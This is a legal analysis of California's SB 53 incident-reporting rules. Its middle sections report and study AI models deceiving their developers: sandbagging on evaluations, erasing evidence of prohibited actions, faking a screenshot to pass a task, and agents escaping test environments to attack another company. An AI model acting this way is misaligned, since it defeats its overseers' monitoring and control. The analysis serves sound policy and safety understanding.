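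The amendments after July also provide little information. This limb already had its present wording in the July version, and the Legislature left it unchanged when it amended the harm conditions in the limbs on model weights and loss of control.

The threshold reading is better, mainly because the number of casualties is part of the risk that has to materialize. The wider reading is still arguable. A court that found "materialization" ambiguous could adopt the wider reading based on the act's purposes, and could cite the awkwardness of "harm resulting from" as some textual support.

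### How lawyers and commentators read the limb

Most published summaries don't explain the part of the definition that covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Mayer Brown repeats the statutory words, and Cal OES's reporting page refers readers to the text of the bill.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states the threshold reading most clearly. It says that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to the figures in the definition of catastrophic risk. The article doesn't argue for this interpretation or mention an alternative, so it shows how informed readers understand the catastrophic-risk category but adds little to the textual case. It also notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, so an interpretation adopted in one state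 could influence the others.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* and the Future of Privacy Forum both shorten this part of the definition to the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, leaving out the word "harm". This fits the threshold reading slightly better, because "harm" adds almost nothing on that reading. The National Law Review refers instead to "any harm" resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The word "any" is not in the statute and suggests the wider reading, but the article gives no reasons for it.

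The law firm ZwillGen interprets the definition more broadly than either reading. According to its summary, an incident counts if a model's behavior causes, or even "materially risks", a death, a serious injury or a loss of control. This would make many near misses reportable, but the catastrophic-harm part of the definition cannot support it because that part requires actual harm.

### Working the numbers

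The two readings give different answers in some cases but not others. The table covers only the catastrophic-harm part of the definition and assumes that the model contributed materially and that no exclusion applies.

| Event | Threshold reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised cyberattack kills 50 people and seriously injures nobody else | Not reportable | Reportable |
| The same attack kills 51 people | Reportable | Reportable |
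| An unsupervised agent steals $400 million on each of three occasions, months apart | Not reportable | Each theft may be reportable |
| The agent steals the same $1.2 billion in one continuous operation | Reportable | Reportable |
| A chemical weapon made with a model's expert-level help kills 12 people | Not reportable, unless at least 39 others suffer serious injuries | Reportable if the weapon could foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 |
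| A human directs a $2 billion cyberattack throughout | Not reportable | Not reportable |

A criminal uses an agent to attack a chain of hospitals, leaving it unsupervised for several days. It disables ventilators, and 50 patients die. On the threshold reading, the developer has nothing to report under this limb until one more person dies or is seriously injured. That may happen much later, if a patient who seemed to be recovering dies a month after the attack. In practice, an attack that kills 50 people will nearly always leave at least one survivor with a serious injury, which brings the total to 51. The wider reading doesn't require a count of victims, because an attack on hospital ventilators obviously carries a risk of more than 50 deaths.

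If an AI agent steals $400 million from each of three banks, the total is $1.2 billion. On the threshold reading, whether the thefts qualify depends on the meaning of "single incident", which the act doesn't define. In July the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would easily have included three thefts carried out under one plan. The Legislature later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court would probably infer that a common plan is no longer enough. If the thefts take place in March, May and September, they are three incidents, each well below $1 billion.

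A shared plan can still produce a single incident if the events are close enough. If an agent uses one software flaw to empty accounts at three banks on the same night, most people would call that one theft with three victims. Cases between these extremes are harder. Someone deciding them would have to consider how much time separated the thefts, whether the agent used the same weakness, and whether anyone had stopped the agent and then had to deal with it again.

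On the wider reading, the developer may have to report even the March theft. If the agent had access to accounts holding $3 billion and happened to take $400 million, a loss above $1 billion was foreseeable. If the accounts never held more than $500 million, the theft carried no such risk, and the wider reading doesn't make it reportable.

The two readings disagree most troublingly if a man with no training in chemistry uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 12 people. On the threshold reading, the developer need not report the attack under this part of the definition unless at least 39 other people are seriously injured. The duty to notify the authorities of an imminent danger within 24 hours covers only critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't apply either unless the attack met another part of the definition. A developer that discovered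 the man's conversations would presumably call the police even though SB 53 didn't require it.

On the wider reading, the attack is reportable if the nerve agent could foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, as it probably could have in a crowded station. But this reading doesn't make every poisoning reportable. If the man had made a single dose of poison with the model's help and put it in one person's drink, the death would not have come from a catastrophic risk, because that dose could never have harmed more than a few people.

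In a hypothetical cyberattack, a hacker uses a frontier model to destroy the records of several insurance companies, causing $2 billion in damage. She chooses each target, reads everything the model produces and approves every command before it runs. The damage is twice the property threshold, but the attack is not one of the listed kinds of conduct because the model acted under meaningful human supervision. The wider reading relaxes only the amount of harm required, so the attack would not qualify under that reading either.

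The text refers to *human* oversight, intervention or supervision and doesn't require the human to have good intentions. A criminal's direction of a model can therefore arguably count, though one might reply that "oversight" is meant to cover only supervision by someone trying to keep the model safe. The July version of the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The Legislature later removed "assist" and added the condition about human oversight, so it seems to have left out attacks like this one deliberately.

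The hacker might have tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, but the model still wouldn't have evaded control. It would be doing what its user told it to do, and the hacker would have evaded the developer's safeguards.

The answer could change if the hacker supervised the model less closely. The word "meaningful" suggests that approving every command without reading it isn't enough. If she chose the targets on Monday and left the model to attack them for the rest of the week, her instructions would probably not be meaningful supervision of what it did on Friday. The developer might then have to report the attack, even though she intended the same damage as when she supervised the model closely.

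## A model that deceives its developer

The deception part of the definition does not require harm, so an event can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The event must meet all five conditions on the deception itself, which are listed in the table below.

The act defines "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" but none of the other terms in this part of the definition. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reused this part almost word for word in a June proposal for federal rules and didn't define those terms either.

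| Element | What the act leaves open | Evidence that could prove it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | Whether the model must intend to deceive | Logs that contradict the model's account; repeated runs under changed conditions | The developer, and sometimes a customer |
| Against the developer | Whether an automated monitor or an outside tester counts | Records of who or what received the false information | The developer, the customer or the tester |
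| To subvert controls or monitoring | What a control is, and whether a failed attempt counts | The model's permissions, monitoring alerts, the actions it concealed | The developer |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | How closely the test must match the behavior | Test plans from before the run | The developer or the tester |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The baseline, and how big an increase must be | Risk assessments from before and after the event | The developer; Cal OES has some summaries |

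Outsiders see little of this evidence. For example, the contents list of an Anthropic risk report includes automatic monitoring of internal coding sessions and monitoring of proposed code changes, and only Anthropic has those records. The developer also decides what the records mean. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with SB 53 and similar laws, describes a process in which OpenAI's own staff investigate a potential incident and then determine whether the law requires a report. Someone who disagrees may be taking a risk by speaking up. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the act doesn't protect contractors, consultants or external auditors, some of whom may have seen the same records.

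### Whether "deceptive" requires intent

In everyday speech, deceiving people means misleading them on purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this part of the definition that way, paraphrasing it as a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The words "to subvert" also suggest a purpose. If a model misreads a dangerous file and reports that it is safe, few people would call the mistake a deceptive technique.

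Purpose is hard to prove even in people, and researchers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs or aims. Several have therefore tried to define deception without assuming that a model has a mind.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The paper counts a system's behavior as deceptive if people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human, even if the system doesn't literally believe or want anything. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk similarly compares a model's conduct to human crimes. But the paper focuses on regular patterns of behavior, while a critical safety incident can be a single event.

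A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception by its effects. A system deceives if its signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, "regardless of mental-state analogues". This definition can be applied to single events, but it seems to exclude failed attempts. SB 53 probably includes them, because a model can use deceptive techniques "to subvert" monitoring without succeeding.

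The definition in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, is easier to apply to a log. It covers "knowing falsehoods", in which a model asserts something it believes to be false. One way to establish what the model believed is to check what information it had already received. If a software tool reports to a model that three tests failed, and the model then tells its supervisor that every test passed, anyone with the log can see the contradiction. *Telling FIBS* intentionally excludes statements that are true but misleading. A model that lists nine things it did and omits the tenth, which was forbidden, has told no falsehood but may mislead its developer just as badly.

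Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, take a stricter approach in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs *because of* the effect on an opponent's mind, and they call only this last kind strategic deception.

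Smith and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether a model planned a deception or acted out of habit. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to convey its preference in a way the monitor missed. It may have planned the concealment, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances to see how the behavior changes. For instance, a developer could tell the model that a forbidden action is now allowed, rerun the task, and check whether the model still hides the action.

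Even a clear lie may be the result of chance, because language models score possible next words and often choose among them partly at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in the program is aimed at misleading anyone. A language model could similarly give a false answer by chance when the truthful one had the higher score. The developer can check the scores, but a customer with only the transcript usually can't.

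A functional definition of deception suits SB 53 better than one that requires conscious intent. The act's definition of an AI model refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so the Legislature was willing to speak of a machine's objectives without settling whether it has a mind. Requiring a mental state that nobody could prove would also leave the limb with almost nothing to cover, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of liberal construction. On this reading, a model uses deceptive techniques if it gives its developer a false or misleading account that conflicts with information it had, and the account serves to weaken the developer's controls or monitoring. This excludes honest mistakes but includes a learned habit of hiding failures, because such a habit can defeat monitoring as thoroughly as a deliberate plan.

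A developer could object that this turns "to subvert" into "with the effect of subverting". The objection has some force, but Shkolnikov suggests a way to test for something closer to purpose: comparing falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that don't. If a model often denies forbidden actions it took but almost never confesses to ones it didn't take, carelessness is a poor explanation.

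This part of the definition doesn't require the deception to originate with the model. Suppose a customer orders a model to disguise a forbidden project as a harmless one so that the developer's monitoring won't detect it. The model has then used deceptive techniques against its developer, which is what the statute describes. That holds even though Shkolnikov would compare the model to a person reading a misleading script, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a deceptive character is really deceiving anyone. The developer's best reply would be that the customer did the deceiving and only used the model as an instrument.

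### Whom the model deceives, and what it subverts

Lies to anyone other than the developer fall outside this part of the definition. Park and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. Even if this had happened in everyday use, this part of the definition would not apply, because the person it deceived was not the developer. Nor would it apply to a model that falsely tells its user it has booked a flight.

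The controls or monitoring must also belong to the model's developer. If a bank runs a frontier model and the model conceals its actions from the bank's security team, the developer would have to report this only if the concealment was also directed at the developer's own checks.

Deceiving an automated monitor should count as deceiving the developer. A company can monitor a model only through its staff and its software, and the definition's reference to "monitoring" would achieve little if it did not cover lies to the programs that do most of the monitoring. Outside testers are a harder case. A firm that the developer hires to check a model before release is arguably part of the developer's monitoring, but an organization testing the model for its own research is not.

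"Controls" clearly includes permissions, filters and isolated test environments. It is less clear whether it includes instructions, such as not to use a certain website. If it did, nearly any disobedience that a model covered up would meet this element. Elsewhere, AGORA's copy of the act requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This suggests that the Legislature had in mind the means of supervising a model, not every preference a developer has about the model's work.

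Safety tests are probably a form of monitoring too. A model that deliberately scores low on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging) hides those abilities from the people who decide which safeguards it needs.

This part of the definition requires deception and subversion together. A model that openly ignores a stop command defies a control without deceiving anyone, so the developer doesn't have to report it under this part. If a model lies about why its code runs slowly, it deceives its developer but probably doesn't weaken any control.

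### The evaluation exclusion

Developers sometimes provoke deception on purpose to learn when it occurs. Without the evaluation exclusion, a company could have to report the deception its own test provoked as a critical safety incident, and companies might run fewer such tests.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test designed to elicit deception. Researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. When the model later reported to its manager, it sometimes concealed the reason for its trade. If a frontier developer ran this test, the exclusion for such evaluations would cover those lies. If the model deceived only a fictional manager, the lies would fall outside this part of the definition anyway, because it covers only deception of the developer.

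The exclusion is harder to apply when a model does something in such a test that nobody planned for. For example, it might falsify the developer's real record of the test instead of lying to the fictional manager. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which could mean deception of the developer in general or the particular kind that occurred. Arnold and Llerena take the narrower reading, asking whether the test was designed to elicit the specific technique. The words "in the context of" support the wider reading, since everything that happens in a deception test happens in its context. But the narrower reading makes more sense of the exclusion, because incident reports are supposed to reveal surprises such as tampering with the real record, not expected results such as a lie the test was designed to elicit.

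Deception during a test designed for another purpose is not excluded. For example, if a model hides what it knows during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the exclusion does not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge rather than provoke deception. A test plan written beforehand is good evidence of the test's purpose, much better than a description written afterwards.

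A broad behavioral audit may try to get a model to lie, seek power and help with crimes. The exclusion should cover the parts that try to get it to lie, because they are designed to elicit deception. An audit that only reviews records of everyday work doesn't elicit any behavior.

Training is not an evaluation in the ordinary sense. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic on the "most concerning single example of deception-related behavior" that it observed while training that model. Anthropic's system card, a document describing the model's tests and their results, covers the example on pages 75 to 80. The example predates the reporting duty. If something similar happened in training today, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply merely because the model was unfinished.

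An exercise that tempts a model to deceive so that the developer can correct it may be both training and an evaluation. Researchers also sometimes train a model to be deceptive and then test whether later safety training removes the behavior. The test is an evaluation of deception, and the exclusion should cover lies the model tells during it, but the earlier training fits the statute's wording less well.

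The exclusion does not cover ordinary internal use, and companies rely on their own models for a great deal of work. Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other tasks. If a model deceives its developer during that work, the developer has to consider whether the deception meets the remaining elements of the definition.

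A model may also be wrong about which setting it is in. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model commented more often on being tested than other recent Claude models did. If a model takes real work for a test and deceives its developer, the exclusion doesn't apply, because it depends on how people designed the evaluation, not on what the model believed. It is less certain whether the exclusion applies when a model takes a test for real work. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 in simulated environments that the company believed the model couldn't tell from real use. If such a simulation only reproduces everyday tasks and the model deceives the developer unprompted, the exclusion probably doesn't cover it, because the exercise was designed to detect misconduct and hardly to elicit it.

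### What the risk has increased from

The last element is the hardest to apply because the act sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The baseline could be the risk that existed before the model did, the risk from the developer's earlier models, or the risk from this model as the developer last assessed it.

Whether risk has increased can depend on which models are used for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that it acts against people's intentions) as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. But the card also describes Sonnet 5 as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models, so the risk from Anthropic's models as a whole may have barely changed.

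Comparing each model with the latest one can also hide a trend. If each of six successive models carried 20 percent more risk than the one before, the risk would almost triple (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99), although a developer might not call any single increase material. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared it with Claude Fable 5, already on general release, and found "no new concerning alignment properties". For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also used a fixed point of comparison. According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April.

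The most suitable baseline for judging whether risk has increased is the developer's last assessment of the model. A deceptive episode usually reveals that the model was already more dangerous than its developer thought, rather than making it more dangerous. Revealing a risk is the most natural meaning of "demonstrates". Large frontier developers should have a written baseline, because they already have to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

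This choice has two drawbacks. Smaller frontier developers don't have to make such assessments, so they may have nothing to compare an episode with. Also, a company that had predicted its model would sometimes deceive it could say that an episode only confirmed the prediction, even though a company that had trusted its model would have to report the same conduct.

Published risk tiers could make the comparison more concrete. In OpenAI's framework, a model in the lowest loss-of-control tier deceives only in narrow, highly prompted scenarios. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. In the highest tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. An episode suggesting that a model belonged in a higher tier than OpenAI had assigned would be a good reason to call the increase material. However, OpenAI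 describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and a single episode can rarely show that a model does something reliably.

### Whether one episode can demonstrate it

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn against drawing conclusions from striking anecdotes. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers should use control conditions and consider more ordinary explanations before concluding that a model is scheming.

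The distinction between capability and propensity helps here. A single case can prove that a model is able to do something, such as get past a monitor, but it is weak evidence that the model tends to do it.

For some developers, proof of the ability could be enough by itself. Anthropic concluded in its assessment of Opus 4.6 that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because it didn't believe the model's deception capabilities were strong enough to invalidate the evidence. If such a model then deceived its developer in a way that the monitoring should have caught but didn't, part of the reasoning behind "very low" would no longer hold.

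Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a lasting tendency to hide forbidden actions. It then finds an episode that is 20 times as likely if the model has the tendency as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent. The model still probably doesn't have the tendency, but the developer now has much more reason to suspect it.

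The act requires only that the episode demonstrate increased *risk*, which is a matter of probability, so the episode can meet that test even though it hasn't shown that the model has the tendency. A developer that waited until it was sure of the tendency would be applying a stricter test than the act does.

The concealed action also matters, because the increase must be in *catastrophic* risk. The deception must therefore relate to a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control that could cause harm on the statutory scale. However skillfully a model lies, hiding a skipped spelling check is very little evidence of such a risk, while hiding an attempt to give itself wider access to the developer's computers is much more. Arnold and Llerena, who discuss this part of the definition in connection with the July 2026 intrusion, also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities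 raise the possible consequences of its actions. If that were enough, this element would exclude almost nothing.

### Two findings from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena describe one case in which a model was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version of it.

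The screenshot was deceptive in the functional sense because it made it look as if the model had done work that it hadn't. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the task was to update an app, unless METR had also designed it to tempt models into cheating. But METR is not the model's developer, and the model was trying to pass a task, not to escape the developer's supervision. A fake web page is also weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. On these facts, the developer doesn't have to report the incident.

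The same behavior would come closer to meeting the definition if it happened inside the developer. Suppose an engineer there asked the model to repair the software that monitors it, and the model submitted a faked picture of a working repair. The model would have deceived its developer about its own monitoring during ordinary internal use. Only the last element would remain in doubt, and it would depend on how long the monitoring was down and what the model could have done during that time.

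Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview are a stronger candidate. Claw Times, a news site, reported in April that these versions deliberately scored low on evaluations to hide their abilities and erased evidence of prohibited actions. The report is a secondhand account of Anthropic's system card, so its details need some caution. The law's definition covers the model only if it exceeded the computing threshold. If the account is accurate, the conduct was deceptive under nearly any definition. Anthropic was probably the target, and hiding abilities or prohibited actions from the people who review them subverts monitoring.

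Whether the exclusion applies depends on where each episode occurred. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of part of the card, lists pilot use, training, an automated behavioral audit and external testing among the sources of evidence. A lie that the audit was designed to elicit would be excluded, but a lie during pilot use would not, and neither would low scores on a test of some other ability.

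The evidence that catastrophic risk increased is mixed. The same summary quotes the card's statement that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model Anthropic had released. But it attributes this mainly to the model's greater capability and describes harmful conduct as rarer than before. The deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, so a general rise in capability isn't enough. Anthropic could also argue that it corrected the early versions before release. That would be only a partial answer, because the reporting duty covers unreleased models and this part of the definition has no exception for a risk that the developer later reduces.

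The developer's evidence may also be incomplete. Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that many of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These criticisms concern a later model and don't show that it was unsafe. But if they also hold for Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have underestimated how often the model deceived it, even if it examined every episode it found.

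## What a developer must do once an event qualifies

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code sets the deadlines, which apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

| Step | What triggers it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| Urgent disclosure | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
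| Amended report | The developer learns more after filing | None, because amending is optional | Cal OES |

### When the 15 days begin

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes the deadline as "within 15 days of the incident", but the enacted section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, counts from "discovering the critical safety incident". For example, a thief might copy a model's weights in March, and somebody's use of the copy might injure a person in October. If the developer learns of the injury on 1 November, it has until 16 November to report the incident, even if it has known about the theft since March.

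The act doesn't define discovery. Under some laws, the reporting deadline starts to run when a company should have known about a problem, but SB 53 has no such wording. A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore get more time to report than a careful one, or never have to report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that they had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it became aware of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If both accounts are right, OpenAI may have learned of the loss of control weeks after it should have.

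It is also unclear whether a developer has discovered an incident when it knows the facts or only when it concludes that they meet the definition. Suppose engineers find on 3 June that a model has falsified the logs of its own actions, and the safety team decides on 24 June that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The report is due on 18 June if the engineers' finding counts as discovery, or on 9 July if the safety team's decision does.

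The text gives some support for starting the deadline when the developer finishes its analysis, since an event that lacks one element isn't a critical safety incident. But a developer could then extend its deadline by delaying the analysis. The option to amend a report also suggests that the Legislature expected developers to file before they knew everything. It is safer to count from the day the staff had the essential facts.

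This uncertainty would matter more under a shorter deadline. The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A developer can do a fair amount of analysis in 15 days but very little in two. Legislators can't introduce a bill to adopt the recommendation until they return on 7 December.

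### The 24-hour rule

The developer must make the urgent disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". That might be the local police for a planned shooting or a health department for a dangerous pathogen.

A developer that makes the 24-hour disclosure probably still has to report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but that phrase normally settles a conflict between two rules, and a developer can follow both of these. For example, it can call the police on Monday and file with Cal OES the following week. A company could argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, but then Cal OES, the state's reviewing agency, might never hear about the most dangerous incidents.

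The provision also requires disclosure "as required by law", which is unclear. The phrase probably means that the developer must follow any other legal requirements when it makes the disclosure, because the rule would add nothing if a developer had to disclose only when another law already required it.

The 24-hour limit applies only to future danger, so a death that has already happened doesn't trigger it unless someone else is in danger. The summary of duties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) wrongly applies the limit to an incident that "involves death or serious bodily injury", though the article later states the rule correctly. The danger may also emerge after the developer has reported the incident. If a developer reports a theft of model weights that led to an injury, and learns a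 month later that the thief is about to attack a hospital, the 24 hours start when it learns of the planned attack.

The rule's main weakness is that it covers only events that already fit one of the definition's four categories. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and gains access to a hospital's drug pumps, so that it can change patients' doses but hasn't yet harmed anyone. Only the deception category can apply without harm, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone until a patient is injured, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way that category describes.

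That result is odd for a rule about imminent deaths, but it follows from the wording. Another law might still require a warning, since the act leaves duties under other laws in place, and SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from giving one voluntarily.

### What goes into the report

SB 53 requires a report to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer is therefore the first to interpret the definition, and often the only one. Cal OES reviews the reports it receives, but if a developer decides that an event doesn't qualify, the act doesn't require it to tell Cal OES or keep a record of the decision, so a mistaken decision not to report may never come to light.

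The act doesn't require a report to include the model's name, the number of people hurt, the steps the developer took to stop the incident, or any logs. Cal OES can presumably ask for these details on its form, because the act lists only what the mechanism must include. But the act doesn't expressly empower the agency to compel an answer.

A developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies can report it anyway. It may hesitate because the report has to explain why the event meets the definition, and the act doesn't prevent the Attorney General from citing that explanation in a lawsuit. But a large developer that fails to report an event because it honestly misreads "loss of control" could be liable. The act excuses a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, though it has no such exception for failing to report.

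A developer "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, even if it learns that the first version was seriously wrong (for example, that 30 people were hurt instead of three). But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, whether in a published document or elsewhere, so knowingly filing a false report could break the law. The ban is harder to apply to a developer that filed an accurate report and then kept quiet about what it learned later.

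### The portal and the people who can use it

Large developers also use the Cal OES portal to submit required summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public, such as customers, outside researchers or victims of an attack, can report incidents there too. The form must ask them for the same four items, although outsiders will often have no way to know whether a model was in internal use or whether it deceived its developer.

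Employees' legal protection depends on whom they tell about a concern. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they make certain disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or colleagues with authority to address the problem. Cal OES isn't on that list. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force, covers reports of legal violations to government agencies, so it should protect an employee who tells Cal OES that the company has illegally failed to report. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the Attorney General.

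### Who sees the report

The Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests because the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account. Mission Local reported that the public learned the details of the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI and from outside investigators OpenAI had given access.

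Incident reports about internal use may get extra protection. Cal OES must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to personnel with a specific need to know. The Legislature may have meant only risk assessments, since this sentence appears beside the rules on them, but the wording is broad enough to include incident reports. If it does include them, Cal OES could use the answer to the question about internal use to identify which reports to restrict.

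Before Cal OES or the Attorney General shares a report with other parts of government, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but it may still decide to share. The act's list of recipients does not include other states, foreign governments or the victims of the incident, so a company whose servers a model attacked has no right to see the developer's report.

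The act doesn't require Cal OES to send reports to the Attorney General, even though only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Legislature seems to have assumed that both offices would hold reports, because it allowed both to pass them on.

The act also does not specify what Cal OES should do after reviewing a report, and it gives the agency no power to inspect the developer's systems or order the developer to fix a fault. Ziosi includes the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the November recommendations would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and would require Cal OES to investigate after each such order.

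### The annual report and the missing numbers

Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymized report that covers only incidents it has reviewed. Some incidents reported by the public may therefore never appear in it. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on disclosures by employees, starting on the same date.

Anonymizing the information will be hard if there are few incidents. If Cal OES reviewed two reports in a year and one concerned an injury covered in the newspapers, most readers could guess the developer. The agency would then have to choose between identifying the company and saying almost nothing. Even with more incidents, as CalMatters noted, the public won't learn which models were involved.

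The Cal OES page doesn't give the number of reports received so far. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had met the definition, that developers had missed incidents, or that they had interpreted the definition narrowly.

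Other figures suggest that relevant events are more common than formal reports. The Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents didn't necessarily require reports, because the loss-of-control part of the definition also requires death or bodily injury. The state learned of this figure through an investigation by the Attorney General, who says OpenAI still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

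Before the act took effect, only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to research that CalMatters cited from a Stanford group whose members include Rishi Bommasani.

### Penalties

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Since the deadline is part of the requirement, a late report can also be a violation. A company that misses both the 24-hour and the 15-day deadlines has arguably committed two violations and could face up to $2 million in penalties. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

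Only the Attorney General can bring the action. According to the National Law Review, the act creates no private right to sue over noncompliance, so a person injured in an unreported incident can't sue under SB 53 for the failure to report.

Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty, but the Attorney General might sue them under another law. The complaint against OpenAI cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Failing to file a report that SB 53 requires could count as an unlawful practice. A smaller developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately left it out of the penalty clause. But the act provides that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law, which favors the Attorney General.

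Enforcement depends on the state learning that a developer has failed to comply. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they receive.

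A developer may one day be able to comply without reporting to California, because Cal OES can designate federal standards as a substitute, and those standards don't have to require reports to the state. A developer that declares it will follow a designated standard and then breaks it violates SB 53.

### What large developers promise in their frameworks

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The act doesn't set a minimum standard for this part, so a company could describe continuous monitoring and an independent review panel, or just name the team that reads complaints. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

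A large developer must comply with the framework it has written. If a company promised to report every escape from a test environment within three days, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million, even if the escape fit none of the four parts of the statute's definition. A company that promised only to follow the statute would not take on that liability. The act therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises close to what the statute already requires.

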